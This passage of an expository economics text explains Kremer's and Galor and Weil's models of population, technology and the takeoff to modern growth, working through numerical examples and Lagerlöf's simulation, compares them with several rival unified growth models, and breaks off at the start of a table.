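The simple model must break down before the date when it predicts infinite population, because real populations can't adjust instantly. Given the slope from Kremer's regression and the last section's 3% ceiling on population growth, population falls behind technology once there are about 5.7 billion people, and income per person starts to rise. Groth calls this the takeoff and points out that it must come well before the date of infinite population.

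Kremer's extended model drops the assumption that population adjusts instantly. Population growth now depends on income: it rises with income when income is low and falls as income rises further. Early on, population is small and technology improves slowly, so income only has to be slightly above subsistence for population growth to keep pace. As population increases, technology improves faster, and income has to be higher for population growth to keep up. Income therefore rises slowly throughout the Malthusian regime instead of staying constant.

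Eventually income reaches the level at which population grows fastest. Technological progress is still speeding up, so income keeps rising, but further increases in income now slow population growth. Crowding then holds income back less, so income grows even faster. The same set of equations therefore produces near-stagnation, a takeoff and a fall in population growth.

The same model can produce explosive or steady growth. If φ = 1 and population keeps growing at high incomes, the growth rate of income rises without limit. If φ is below 1 and population growth settles at a constant positive rate, technology growth also becomes constant. In Kremer's example, φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2, which makes population growth proportional to population in the Malthusian past and gives steady technology growth of 2% a year when population grows at 1%. Accelerating growth in the past is therefore compatible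 with steady growth in the future, as long as population stops responding to output as it did in the Malthusian past.

Much of this result depends on the hump, which is an assumption. Kremer chose its shape because studies had found that population growth rose with income over most of history, while fertility fell with income in recent times. He listed several possible reasons for the fall, including the rising value of parents' time and of education. But the model leaves out parents' decisions about how many children to have, so it can't explain why the hump exists or why income should reach the top of it in one century rather than another.

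## The Galor–Weil model, step by step

*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 1997; final version 2000) explains Kremer's hump in population growth by making family size a decision inside the model. Parents choose how many children to have and how much to educate each one, a choice economists call the quantity-quality trade-off. Earlier explanations mostly attributed falling birth rates to high incomes, whereas Galor and Weil attribute them to the speed of technological change, which makes education more valuable.

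Each period in the model is one generation. People are children in one period and parents in the next, and each child has only one parent. The population therefore stays constant if each parent has one child, and grows by 50% a generation if each has 1.5 children.

### Land, skill and time

The production function is close to the earlier farming formula:

Y = H^β × (A × X)^(1−β)

X is the fixed amount of land and A is technology. H is total skilled labour, the number of workers L multiplied by each worker's human capital h. Technology multiplies land here instead of the whole expression, so a 1% improvement in technology has the same effect as 1% more land and can support 1% more people at the same income, compared with about 3% in Kremer's version. Population and technology therefore grow at the same rate in the Malthusian regime.

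Nobody in the model owns land, so workers keep everything they produce. A person who worked all the time would earn

z = h^β × (A × X / L)^(1−β)

Galor and Weil call this potential income. They left out capital and landowners because including both would have made the model impossible to solve, but they argue that the main results would still hold.

Parents can't work all the time, because children need looking after. Each child takes a fraction τ of a parent's time for basic care and a further fraction e for education. A parent with n children spends n(τ + e) of the available time on them and works for the rest, which leaves consumption of

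c = z × (1 − n(τ + e))

Parents value their own consumption and the combined human capital of their children, n × h′, where h′ is the human capital of each child. Their satisfaction is

c^(1−γ) × (n × h′)^γ

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about children relative to consumption. There is one more restriction: consumption cannot fall below a subsistence level c̃.

### Income and family size

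With preferences of this form, parents devote a fixed share γ of their potential income to children, provided that the rest covers subsistence. Since children cost time, this means a fixed share γ of their time. A higher wage lets parents afford more children, but it also raises the earnings they give up for each hour of childcare. The two effects cancel exactly, and the number of children is

n = γ / (τ + e)

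whatever the parents earn.

Poorer parents don't have this freedom, because a share 1−γ of their potential income would not feed them. They work until they have earned c̃ and spend the remaining time on children:

n = (1 − c̃/z) / (τ + e)

When the potential income of parents at the subsistence constraint rises, they can earn their subsistence in fewer hours and raise more children. The constraint stops binding once their potential income, z, reaches c̃/(1−γ).

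Suppose that basic care of a child takes 15% of a parent's time (τ = 0.15), that γ is 0.225, and that nobody educates their children. Income is measured in units of subsistence consumption, so c̃ = 1. A parent with a potential income of 1.18 then has one child, and a parent with 1.29 has 1.5. Further increases in income don't change family size, so a parent with 10 also has 1.5. A rise of about 10% in potential income, from 1.18 to 1.29, therefore takes the population from zero growth to 50% a generation, or 2% a year with generations of 20 years.

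This is the model's Malthusian part. The subsistence constraint partly stands in for other effects of higher incomes, which also raise population growth by improving health and keeping more infants alive. Galor and Weil could have made the effect gradual, with fertility rising quickly at low incomes and levelling off at higher incomes, but the sharp cutoff keeps the mathematics simpler.

In this model, higher income alone never leads parents to choose fewer children, at any income level, so rising income cannot by itself cause the demographic transition. Once parents have escaped subsistence, only an increase in e can reduce n.

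### When education starts to pay

The argument about education goes back to the economist Theodore Schultz, who studied farming in the 1960s. Where methods have stayed the same for generations, farmers already use their resources well and children learn what they need by watching their parents, so formal schooling adds little. When methods change quickly, parents' knowledge goes out of date, and people who can work out how to use something new have an advantage.

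Galor and Weil therefore make human capital depend on education e and on the rate of technological progress g. Progress erodes human capital by making old skills less useful, and education protects against the erosion. They also assume that better technology raises output by more than the erosion lowers it.

The last step fixed the total time that parents spend on children, so e only determines how they divide that time. They choose the e that makes n × h′ as large as possible, which means making

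h(e, g) / (τ + e)

as large as possible. A little more education is worth having if it raises a child's human capital by a larger percentage than it raises the time cost of the child. Income has dropped out of this comparison, so rich and poor parents make the same choice. The only thing that affects it is g.

Galor and Weil assume that when technology is not advancing, even the first hour of schooling is worth less than what parents give up to provide it. Faster progress makes that hour more valuable, and at some rate ĝ it is worth exactly what they give up. Parents provide no schooling when progress is slower than ĝ, but as it speeds up beyond ĝ, they educate their children more and have fewer of them.

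The original paper describes h(e, g) only by its general shape. Lagerlöf (2005), in *The Galor-Weil Model Revisited*, which appeared in a journal the following year, gave it a specific formula in order to simulate the model:

h = (e + ρτ) / (e + ρτ + g)

Here ρ is the part of basic care that also teaches a child something, so children without schooling still have some human capital. A small increase in e raises h at the percentage rate g / ((e + ρτ)(e + ρτ + g)) and raises the cost of a child at the percentage rate 1/(τ + e). Setting the two equal gives (e + ρτ)² = gτ(1−ρ), so the best choice is

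e = √(gτ(1−ρ)) − ρτ

or zero if this is negative. The threshold is ĝ = ρ²τ/(1−ρ).

With τ = 0.15 and an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the threshold is 7.5% a generation. Consider a parent who spends 0.225 of the available time on children and can have either 1.5 children without education or one child with e = 0.075. If technology improves by 3.75% a generation, an uneducated child has human capital of 0.67 and an educated one 0.80. Multiplying by the number of children gives 1.0 for the larger family and 0.8 for the smaller one, so the parent prefers more children. If technology improves by 30%, human capital falls to 0.20 for an uneducated child and 0.33 for an educated one. The totals are then 0.30 for the larger family and 0.33 for the smaller one, so the parent prefers to educate one child.

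Education in the model depends on how fast technology changes rather than on how advanced it is. Galor and Weil also considered letting the return to education rise with the level of technology. Even a constant population would then eventually reach a takeoff, because technology would keep improving until schooling became worthwhile. But this assumes that new technology favoured skilled workers throughout history, and parts of the Industrial Revolution favoured unskilled ones. Their own assumption requires only that education be useful while people adjust to new technology.

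### Three stages as population grows

The last equation gives the rate of progress, which depends on the education of the working generation and on the number of people:

g = g(e, L)

A larger population has more ideas, as in Kremer's model. It also creates a larger market for them and spreads them faster. Educated people are more likely to improve technology, but some progress takes place even without education.

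Education and progress therefore depend on each other. For a given population size, they are in a steady state when the current generation's education produces a rate of progress that leads parents to choose the same education for their children. Galor and Weil show that the number of steady states changes as the population grows.

In a small population, uneducated people improve technology at a rate well below ĝ. Parents therefore have no reason to educate their children, and the next generation is uneducated too. Zero education is the only steady state, and it is stable. If one generation became educated, progress would speed up for a while, but not enough to persuade its members to educate their own children as well as their parents had educated them, so education would shrink back to zero.

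A medium-sized population has two stable steady states. Uneducated people still produce too little progress to make schooling worthwhile, so stagnation can continue. But a well-educated generation would now produce enough progress to keep education going. A tipping point separates the two states. If education starts above it, it grows from one generation to the next, and if it starts below, it disappears. Two societies of the same size could end up in different states because of their histories. An economy that has always been stagnant stays that way unless a large shock carries it past the tipping point.

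When the population is large enough, technology improves faster than ĝ even if no one is educated. Parents then start educating their children, so stagnation is no longer a steady state and only the modern steady state remains.

The feedback between population and technology carries the economy through these stages, while education stays at zero and income hardly moves.

### Leaving a stable state without a push

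The Malthusian steady state is stable for any given population below the critical size, so the economy returns to it after a plague or a good harvest. But the population keeps growing, and once it passes the critical size, the steady state disappears and the economy moves away from it without any shock. Galor and Weil therefore call it a "pseudo steady state".

In earlier models of stagnation, the low steady state was usually fixed, and an economy needed an outside push to escape it. Le Fur (2025), in *Inside the black box of population growth*, traces several of these models to the 1950s, when Richard Nelson and Harvey Leibenstein, like Solow, described poor economies caught in such a state. In 1958 the economist Buttrick pointed out that slow changes in fertility, culture or technology could instead make the low steady state disappear. Buttrick called it "a real advantage" that this explanation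 of the Industrial Revolution needed no lucky outside events. Growth theorists did little with the idea at the time because most of them kept treating population growth as given.

Galor has two main objections to a takeoff caused by a shock. One is that historians have not found a shock of the right size. Technology improved gradually during the Industrial Revolution, and incomes did not suddenly jump. The other is that the predicted order of events doesn't match history. In a 1990 model by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura, a large shock moves the economy from high fertility and low income to low fertility and high income, so fertility should fall as soon as income starts to rise. But in most countries population growth went up first and came down later.

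Galor describes the transition as an inevitable result of the interaction between population and technology, with geography, culture and policy affecting only its timing. That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a large enough population can push progress past ĝ even if nobody is educated. If a larger population stopped speeding up progress before that point, the population would keep growing slowly forever and nobody would ever go to school.

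### The takeoff in numbers

Lagerlöf's version uses a simple formula for progress:

g = (e + ρτ) × a

where a rises in proportion to population, up to a maximum. Without education, progress is ρτ × a. Setting this equal to the threshold ĝ shows that parents start educating their children when a passes ρ/(1−ρ), which is 1 when ρ = 0.5. These formulas skip the stage with two stable steady states, so the economy goes directly from having only the stagnant one to having only the modern one. Lagerlöf notes that slightly different formulas would bring the middle stage back, and would probably make the transition much faster.

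With a fixed at 2, τ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.5, the feedback raises both education and the rate of progress over several generations. The first generation has no education and improves technology by 15%. This is above the threshold, so its members spend 3.1% of their time educating each child. Those children go on to improve technology by 21% and spend 5.1% of their time on each child of their own. The next generation improves it by 25% and spends 6.3%. Education eventually settles at 7.5% of a parent's time per child, and progress at 30% a generation, twice the rate the same number of people would achieve without education.

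Once the feedback settles, progress equals a²τ(1−ρ). Doubling a doubles the rate of progress below the threshold but quadruples it above the threshold, because there a larger population speeds up progress both directly and by making education worthwhile.

The next table shows what happens if a rises from 0.5 to 2 slowly enough for education and income to settle at each step, with γ = 0.225 as before.

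| a | Education per child, % of a parent's time | Technology growth, % a generation | Children per parent above subsistence | Children per parent after income settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| 1.25 | 1.9 | 11.7 | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.75 | 16.9 | 1.2 | 1.17 |
| 1.75 | 5.6 | 23.0 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 30.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The fourth column gives the number of children that parents choose once they have escaped subsistence. It falls from 1.5 to 1 as education rises. At low values of a, however, parents are still at subsistence. If they had 1.5 children each when technology was growing by 7.5%, the population would far outgrow technology, land would become scarce, and income would drop until they could afford only about 1.08 children each. The last column accounts for this limit.

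### Why population growth rises and then falls

Faster progress affects family size in two opposite ways. It raises potential income, which allows parents who are still at subsistence to spend more time on children. It also makes education more valuable, so each child takes up more of that time.

In the example, the income effect is stronger until a reaches about 1.54. Until then, population growth matches technology growth and rises with it, to a peak of about 18% a generation. By the peak, parents are spending the full 0.225 of their time on children, and extra income no longer increases that time. Education continues to rise, so the number of children falls. Technology now grows faster than the population can, and potential income rises without returning to its old level. At a = 2, each parent has one child and the population stops growing. In general, the model does not determine where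 population growth ends up after the transition, which matters a great deal for whether growth stays steady.

Growth was vulnerable between the takeoff and the fall in fertility, because a growing population used up much of the gain in output. Galor and Weil suggest that Europe may have benefited from importing grain and sending emigrants overseas in the 19th century, which eased the shortage of land just when it was most likely to hold incomes back. They don't expect today's poor countries to follow the same path. These countries can import technology without first building up a large population, and imported medicine has made their populations grow faster than Europe's ever did.

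The model is less successful at producing the rise in income during the post-Malthusian regime. Galor and Weil acknowledge in a footnote that if the model is taken literally, measured income per person doesn't rise at all in this phase. Until parents escape subsistence, each one produces exactly c̃ and devotes any spare time to raising children, which the model doesn't count as output. If parents paid schools and nannies instead, that spending would count and measured income would rise.

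In the example, even potential income rises by only about 10% before fertility stops responding to it. Maddison estimates that income per person in Western Europe rose by about 60% between 1820 and 1870, while population growth was also increasing. Most of this mismatch comes from the sharp subsistence cutoff. With the smoother preferences that Galor and Weil mention, and the same values of τ and γ, potential income would have to double to raise fertility in an uneducated population from one child per parent to 1.25. Measured income would rise as well, so these preferences seem to describe the 19th century better, although they make the model harder to analyse.

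### Lagerlöf's simulation

Galor and Weil used diagrams and never put numbers into their model. Lagerlöf did, using 20-year generations, and chose the main values as follows.

| Quantity | Value | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| β, exponent on labour | 0.6 | Used in Hansen and Prescott's model |
| τ, basic care per child | 0.15 | Spending on children was about 14.5% of American output in 1992 |
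| ρ and the maximum of a | 0.879 and 11.42 | Together they give modern income growth of 2.4% a year and education spending of 7.5% of income |
| γ, weight on children | 0.225 | Makes the modern population constant |
| Starting population | 5% of the level at which education begins | Gives about 600 years of stagnation |

In the simulation, population and technology first grow slowly, then speed up together. Population growth later falls, while technology growth keeps rising and then levels off. Income per worker grows slowly for a long time after technology begins to accelerate, because the growing population offsets most of the gain. Lagerlöf compared these paths with Maddison's growth rates for Western Europe and concluded that the model could reproduce the historical pattern.

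The order of events and the hump in population growth are results of the model, because Lagerlöf didn't choose any parameter specifically to produce them. But he picked ρ and the maximum of a so that income would eventually grow at 2.4% a year, and γ so that population growth would end at zero, so the simulation isn't evidence that the model predicts either number. The length of the stagnation also depends on the starting population. A smaller one would give a longer Malthusian regime without changing the shape of the takeoff, and the simulated 600 years are a small part of the actual Malthusian regime.

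The choice of ρ makes a large difference. With ρ = 0.5 and the other values from the earlier example, technology growth of 30% a generation and a labour exponent of 0.6 give income growth of only about 0.5% a year. Reaching 2.4% with the same level of education requires Lagerlöf's much higher ρ, which raises the threshold for education from 7.5% to about 96% a generation. But the population can't grow by more than 50% a generation, so technology growth overtakes population growth well before it reaches that threshold. On these numbers, income begins to rise above subsistence at about half the population needed for education to start.

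Galor and Weil assumed the opposite order, with education starting before technology could outpace the fastest possible population growth. In Lagerlöf's version, education ends the population boom, but it isn't needed to start the rise in income. At maximum fertility, the population takes less than two generations to reach the size at which education starts, so the difference is barely visible in a graph of several centuries. Lagerlöf's order may even be more realistic, because Galor argues that schooling played little part in the first phase of the Industrial Revolution.

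The simulation also produced large cycles in population, which Galor and Weil had not emphasised. When there are few people, each has plenty of land, so families are large. The next generation is then crowded, income falls close to subsistence, and parents can afford very few children. Population drops and the cycle begins again. Lagerlöf averaged the main graphs over five generations to make the long-run pattern visible. The cycles die out after the takeoff, and Lagerlöf relates this to European population growth, which fluctuated a great deal before modern times and much less since. He argues that epidemics and famines tend to kill more people when land is crowded, but doesn't claim that the Black Death was one of the model's cycles.

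These cycles are sensitive to τ, the share of a parent's time that each child takes. If τ is below about 0.135, the cycles become so violent that the population dies out. This is a concern because Lagerlöf's source for the value of 0.15 includes some school spending, and removing it would lower the figure to a little over 0.10. With τ at 0.28, the cycles almost disappear and the model's other results change little, although 28% of a parent's time for each child seems high.

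Longer lives don't remove the cycles either. Lagerlöf let adults survive into further periods and adjusted γ to keep the modern population constant. When a quarter of adults died each generation, the later cycles were milder, but maximum fertility was also lower. Population growth then stayed flat for more than ten generations before declining, and the hump the model was built to explain largely disappeared.

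## Other unified models and what drives each one

In the Galor–Weil model, education ends the population boom and makes technology improve faster. Other models produce a similar history without schooling, or with schooling that spreads for a different reason. We can compare these models by what starts the takeoff, what lowers population growth, and what sets the long-run growth rate.

### Farms and factories

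Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, keep the fixed rates of technological progress that rule out a takeoff in simpler models, but they give the economy two technologies. (The final article appeared in 2002, and the numbers that follow come from the draft.) Farms and factories make the same product, but only farms need land. With the exponents that they chose,

farm output = F × K^0.1 × L^0.6 × X^0.3

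factory output = S × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where K and L are the capital and workers in each sector, X is land, and F and S are the levels of the two technologies. Each period lasts 35 years. Farm technology improves by 3.2% a period and factory technology by 51.8%, or about 0.09% and 1.2% a year. Factory technology exists from the start, but at first it is too unproductive for anyone to use.

A factory owner has to pay the going wage w and the going rental price of capital r. With the best mix of workers and machines, producing one unit of output costs (r/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6 / S. Since a unit of output is worth exactly one unit, factories pay for themselves when

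S > (r/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6

In the Malthusian regime, population growth cancels the improvement in farming, so the wage and the price of capital stay constant. The right-hand side therefore stays constant too, while S rises every period and must eventually exceed it. The takeoff happens without a shock, a new kind of invention or a better-educated workforce.

Hansen and Prescott call the transition inevitable as long as both technologies keep improving and institutions don't stop people from adopting the new one. In Dale Jorgenson's earlier model of a traditional and a modern sector, published in 1961, population growth could instead keep an economy in the traditional sector permanently, as Le Fur explains.

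Once factories open, workers and capital move off the land and crowding matters less. In the simulation, it takes three generations for the share of workers and capital on farms to fall below 1%. The economy then behaves like the one in Solow's model. Income per worker grows 2% a year, doubling every 35 years, because Hansen and Prescott chose the growth rate of factory technology to match growth in rich countries after the Second World War.

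Hansen and Prescott also took the path of population growth from data. Using Robert Lucas's figures for different regions of the world since 1750, they assumed that population growth rises with living standards until these reach twice their Malthusian level. Growth then peaks at 2% a year, which doubles the population every 35 years and is nearly three times the rate in Western Europe between 1820 and 1870. As living standards rise further, population growth slows, and it stops when they reach 18 times the Malthusian level. This puts numbers on Kremer's hump, but Hansen and Prescott acknowledge that their theory does not explain why population growth falls.

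Galor lists as an open question in the field whether modern growth would have been possible without the demographic transition. In this model, growth would have been sustained even without the fall in population growth, because factories don't use land and a growing workforce only needs more machines. In the Galor–Weil model, land always remains an input, so population growth always holds income back.

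Because its two rates are fixed, the model fits the distant past poorly. If farm technology always improves at 0.09% a year, population grows at a constant 0.3% a year, which is about right for England in the centuries before 1800. But like any single fixed rate, this one gives far too few people when projected back to the year 1. The model therefore explains the takeoff but not why population growth had been speeding up for thousands of years.

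The assumed rate for factories is also hard to test. At 1.2% a year, factory technology would have been about 150,000 times less productive a thousand years before anyone adopted it, but this can't be checked because there were no factories to measure.

### Paying inventors

Population has no effect on technology in Hansen and Prescott's model. Jones (2001), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, puts the feedback between people and ideas back in and simulates it from 25,000 BCE onwards. The equation for ideas is close to the flexible one that Kremer used, except that only some people are inventors:

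dA/dt = r × (π × L)^ψ × A^φ

Here π is the share of total output that society pays to inventors. It stands for patents, prizes and anything else that lets people profit from their ideas. People can choose to invent or to produce goods, so both activities must pay the same per person. If inventors receive 1% of output, they must be 1% of the workforce, so the number of inventors is π × L.

Invention can speed up because population grows or because inventors receive a larger share of income. Raising that share from 1% to 5% increases the number of inventors as much as a fivefold rise in population, which would take about 600 years at the growth rate of 1500–1820. Better rewards for inventors can therefore bring the takeoff forward by centuries.

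In the simulation, the rise in this share is the most important factor in the transition to modern growth. If Jones holds the share down, the takeoff comes centuries later. It still happens because the growing population eventually supplies enough inventors.

He therefore answers the title's question with a qualified yes. An industrial revolution was inevitable if the feedback between population and ideas was strong enough, but its date depended on how well societies rewarded invention. As in Kremer's model, there would have been no takeoff if the feedback had been too weak.

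The model takes the share paid to inventors as given, and nobody knows what that share was for most of history. The result therefore shows how large an effect a change in rewards could have, but it's weaker evidence that rewards changed by that amount at the right time. If something else made people more inventive in the 18th century, such as cheaper books or a new scientific culture, the simulation couldn't distinguish it from a change in rewards.

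Jones does explain the fall in birth rates, and the explanation is the one that Galor and Weil rejected. Higher wages let parents afford more children but also make their time more expensive, and in Jones's model these two effects don't cancel. In a simple version of Jones's preferences, the number of children above some minimum is proportional to

(c − c̄)^γ / w

where c is consumption, c̄ is subsistence, w is the wage and γ now measures how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If γ is below 1, this ratio first rises with the wage and then falls.

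Suppose γ = 0.5, c̄ = 1, and children take up so little time that consumption nearly equals the wage. The ratio is 0.4 when the wage is 1.25 times subsistence and peaks at 0.5 when it is twice subsistence. It then falls to 0.4 at five times subsistence and 0.3 at ten times. Death rates also fall as people become better off, which adds to population growth in the early stages.

The hump depends on γ. If γ = 1, the ratio rises towards 1 and never falls, so richer parents never choose smaller families. This is close to what Galor and Weil assumed, so they needed education to reduce fertility in their model. In both models, the demographic transition results from parents' choices, but those choices depend on an assumption about preferences that economists can't easily check for people who lived in 1800.

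In Jones's model, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of inventors grows, because new ideas get harder to find and steady progress requires ever more inventors. Paying inventors a larger share of income can speed up growth for a long time, but the share can't rise above 100%, so raising it can't sustain growth forever.

### Selection for educated children

Galor and Moav's *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth* (2002) keeps most of the Galor–Weil model but removes the effect of population size on technology, so progress depends only on the average level of education. Changes in the mix of parents in the population, rather than population growth, drive the model.

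The model has two types of people, and children inherit their parents' type. "Quality" types care more about their children's education and provide some even when technology is not improving. "Quantity" types care less and provide education only when technology improves fast enough. At the start, almost everyone is a quantity type, so average education and technological progress are close to zero.

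People who prefer educated children can end up with more children, because families near subsistence have as many as they can afford and educated people earn more. In the earlier example, basic care of a child takes 15% of a parent's time and subsistence consumption is 1, so a quantity type with a potential income of 1.18 has one child. Suppose a quality type spends a further 3% of their time educating each child, but has a potential income 5% higher because they were educated themselves. They can afford about 1.06 children.

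With that advantage, quality types would grow from 1% to 10% of the population in a little over 40 generations. If education raised income by less than about 4%, however, quality types would have fewer children than quantity types and would gradually disappear. Galor and Moav assume the payoff is large enough to prevent this.

As quality types become more common, average education rises and technology improves faster. Once their share passes a critical level, the stagnant steady state disappears, as it does in the Galor–Weil model when population is large enough. Quantity types then start educating their children too, and progress speeds up further. Fertility rises and then falls for the same reasons as in the Galor–Weil model.

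The takeoff also reverses the direction of selection. When both types are well above subsistence, they spend the same share of their time on children. In the example, that share is 22.5%, so quantity types have 1.5 children and quality types have 1.25, if their education choices have not changed. Quantity types therefore become more common again. Galor and Moav argue that growth continues anyway, because by then technology changes so fast that even quantity types want educated children. The long-run growth rate depends on how much education they provide and how effectively it improves technology.

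In this account, earlier bursts of invention died out because too few parents were willing to respond by educating their children, rather than because the population was too small to keep progress going, as in the Galor–Weil model. The account also predicts that richer families had more children before the transition and fewer after it. Galor and Moav cite an estimate by George Boyer that a 10% rise in the annual income of English farm labourers raised birth rates by 4.4% in the early 19th century. But any model in which poor families have as many children as they can afford predicts something similar, so the estimate is weak evidence for selection.

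The evidence for selection itself is mostly indirect. Galor and Moav argue that the nearly 10,000 years between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution were long enough for humans to evolve. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread in populations that kept dairy animals. They also cite studies of Danish twins in which genes accounted for slightly more than a quarter of the variation in how many children people had. Neither finding shows that a preference for educating children was heritable, or that it became more common before 1800.

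Galor and Moav concede that the historical data are too poor to confirm their hypothesis. As support, they note that European universities grew faster than the population from the 11th century onwards, but rising wealth, the needs of the church or a demand for lawyers could explain that equally well. The equations would work the same way if parents passed on their attitudes through upbringing rather than genes. That makes the mechanism more plausible over a few centuries, but also harder to distinguish from a general change in culture.

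Few growth modellers have taken up the idea. Collins (2011), in *Natural selection and economic growth*, called the paper "somewhat of an outlier" and knew of only one similar paper that modelled the Industrial Revolution as a result of natural selection.

The steady growth at the end of this model can also break down. *Economic growth and evolution* (Collins, Baer and Weber, 2014) simulated the model and reproduced the stagnation and takeoff, then added a third type of person with a very strong preference for many children. Such people have the largest families once incomes are high, so they become more common and average education falls. Population size doesn't affect technology in this model, so the larger population can't make up for the lost education, and the economy can fall back into the Malthusian regime. Modern growth is therefore stable only if no such type exists or something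 else stops it from spreading.

### Two stable states and a lucky shock

In the three models so far, the takeoff comes from slow changes that build up inside the economy or in its technology. In *Human Capital, Fertility, and Economic Growth* (Becker, Murphy and Tamura 1994, a reprint of their 1990 article), it depends on luck. The economy in this model has two stable states, one with large families and hardly any human capital, and another with small families and high human capital, which may keep growing.

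Two assumptions allow both states to last. The first is that education becomes more productive when teachers are better educated, so the return to human capital rises, at least for a while, with the amount people already have. The second is that parents give less weight to each child's future the more children they have, so parents with large families invest little in each child.

Suppose that parents value a unit of consumption by each child at 0.5/√n of a unit of their own, where n is the number of children. With four children the weight is 0.25, so an investment has to return at least four times its cost to be worthwhile. With one child it only has to return twice its cost. Large families reduce the return as well, because the children will spend more of their own adult lives on childcare and less using their skills. In the authors' formula, the return is A × (T − vn), where A measures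 the productivity of education, T is adult working time and v is the time each child takes. If A = 3, T = 1 and v = 0.1, the return is 1.8 with four children and 2.7 with one. Parents of four don't invest, and parents of one do. (In the full model, parents choose n as well.)

A threshold level of human capital separates the two states. Below it, parents invest too little to replace what wears out, and the economy returns to stagnation. Above it, investment raises wages, which makes parents' time more expensive. They then tend to have fewer children, which encourages more investment. A temporary shock can therefore have a permanent effect if it carries the economy over the threshold. Becker and colleagues mention better ways of using coal, improved rail and ocean transport, and freer trade as possible shocks. They think the timing and size of these changes required "considerable luck", but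 point out that very unlikely combinations of events do occur over thousands of years.

A growing economy recovers if a war destroys its machines, because people invest more afterwards. But if a conqueror kills its educated class, the economy can fall below the threshold and return to stagnation.

Galor objects that a jump should make fertility fall at once, whereas in Europe it rose first. The model can partly explain this rise. When people have very little human capital and most of the cost of a child is food and housing, higher income can raise fertility. But fertility must be below its stagnant-state level by the time the economy reaches the threshold, so a period of rising incomes and unusually large families can occur only while the economy could still fall back into stagnation.

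Fertility in England and Wales peaked in 1871, according to figures that Galor and Moav cite. By then the British economy had been growing for decades. Hansen and Prescott cite Angus Maddison's estimates that output per hour in 1870 was about two and a half times its 1780 level. To fit these dates, a defender of the model would have to say that Britain had still not passed the point of no return in 1870 and that a series of lucky shocks had sustained its growth for the previous ninety years, which is possible but would require a lot of luck.

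The stagnant state also matches the Malthusian regime poorly. The model leaves out land, so crowding doesn't limit population. It correctly predicts more births in the stagnant state than in the modern one, but it has no child mortality, so it can't explain why population grew so slowly for thousands of years. Because nothing accumulates during stagnation, the model also gives no reason for population growth to accelerate before the takeoff.

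Long-run growth in this model comes from human capital, which each generation passes on and increases. The growth rate is constant only if the productivity of teaching children rises in exact proportion to their parents' human capital. With even slightly diminishing returns, human capital and income eventually stop growing.

### Longer lives, child labour and women's wages

Several other models keep the general outline but give parents a different reason to choose smaller families. In a 2005 model by Matteo Cervellati and Uwe Sunde, people who expect to live longer have more years to use an education, so more of them get one. Their knowledge then improves both technology and the next generation's life expectancy. Moshe Hazan and Hosny Zoabi objected the same year that longer lives make every child more valuable to parents, whether educated or not. Parents who want their children to live long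 and earn well may therefore have no reason to choose fewer, better-educated children.

Matthias Doepke's *Accounting for Fertility Decline During the Transition to Growth* (2001) focuses on government policy. Working children bring in income, so they cost their parents less. Restrictions on child labour remove that income and make schooling relatively cheaper. Doepke found that these restrictions had a large effect on how quickly fertility fell, while education subsidies had a minor one.

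In a 1996 model by Galor and Weil, physical strength matters less as machines accumulate, so women's wages rise relative to men's. Because women do most of the childcare in the model, this raises the cost of a child more than it raises the family's income, and couples have fewer children.

These explanations can be combined, since a country can restrict child labour while women's wages and life expectancy are both rising. Together they readily explain why birth rates fell, but the overlap makes it hard to attribute the fall to one cause.

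### Similar paths from different causes

The next table compares the main models.

| Model | What starts the takeoff | What lowers population growth | What sets long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galor and Weil | Population becomes large enough for progress to make schooling worthwhile | Fast technological change leads parents to have fewer, better-educated children | How quickly an educated population improves technology |
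| Hansen and Prescott | Factory technology improves until factories can cover their costs | An assumed relation with living standards, taken from data | The assumed growth rate of factory technology |
| Jones | A growing population has more ideas, and inventors receive a larger share of output | Higher wages make parents' time more expensive | Growth in the number of inventors |
| Galor and Moav | Parents who favour education become common enough | Fast technological change, as in the Galor–Weil model | How quickly an educated population improves technology, whatever its size |
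| Becker and colleagues | A lucky shock lifts human capital above a threshold | Higher wages make parents' time more expensive | How productively parents' time creates human capital |

All of these models except the last, which has trouble with the order of events, produce a long period of near-constant income, a takeoff, and population growth that rises and then falls. Their causes are quite different. Two of them don't require schooling, and in two of them population size has no effect on technology. Early estimates of income and population are too rough to tell most of the models apart, although they are not strictly observationally equivalent, which would mean that they imply the same data over the period we can observe.

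These models reproduce the broad path of economic history partly because their builders already knew it. Hansen and Prescott could choose a population function with the right shape, Jones a share for inventors, and Galor and Moav a starting number of quality types. Many other models would also reproduce the broad path, so more specific evidence is more useful. For example, the acceleration of population growth before 1800 counts against a fixed rate of progress in farming, and the late peak in British fertility counts against a single jump.

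The choice between Hansen and Prescott's model and Jones's matters more for predicting the future than for explaining the past. If the world's population stopped growing, income would keep rising by 2% a year in Hansen and Prescott's model. In Jones's model, income growth would slow because the number of inventors would eventually stop growing too.

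## Why growth levels off in these models, and when it would not

In the Galor–Weil model, education and the rate of technological progress stay constant in the modern regime only if the population does. Both keep rising if the population keeps growing, and both fall if it shrinks. Galor and Weil say the model makes "no firm prediction" about which will happen, except that population growth falls once parents have escaped subsistence.

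The model does not settle this point because Galor and Weil specified only the general shape of its functions. The numerical example uses specific formulas, so we can work out what eventually happens to its population. The earlier table stopped at a = 2, where each parent has one child.

### How smaller families check the scale effect

In the example, a measures how much the size of the population speeds up progress, and it rises in proportion to population. Once education has settled, parents spend 0.075 × (a − 1) of their time educating each child, on top of 0.15 for basic care. Parents above subsistence give 0.225 of their time to children in total, so each has

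n = 0.225 / (0.15 + 0.075 × (a − 1)) = 3 / (1 + a)

children. At a = 1.75 that is 1.09 children, and at a = 3 it would be only 0.75. The population therefore grows when a is below 2 and shrinks when a is above 2. The scale effect that sped up growth throughout the Malthusian regime ends up limiting itself, because the faster progress it brings makes families smaller.

The population overshoots a little on the way because progress depends on the schooling of today's workers, which their parents chose when there were fewer people. The next table starts at a = 1.75 with education settled at that level.

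| Generation | a | Children per parent | Technology growth, % a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 1.09 | 23.0 |
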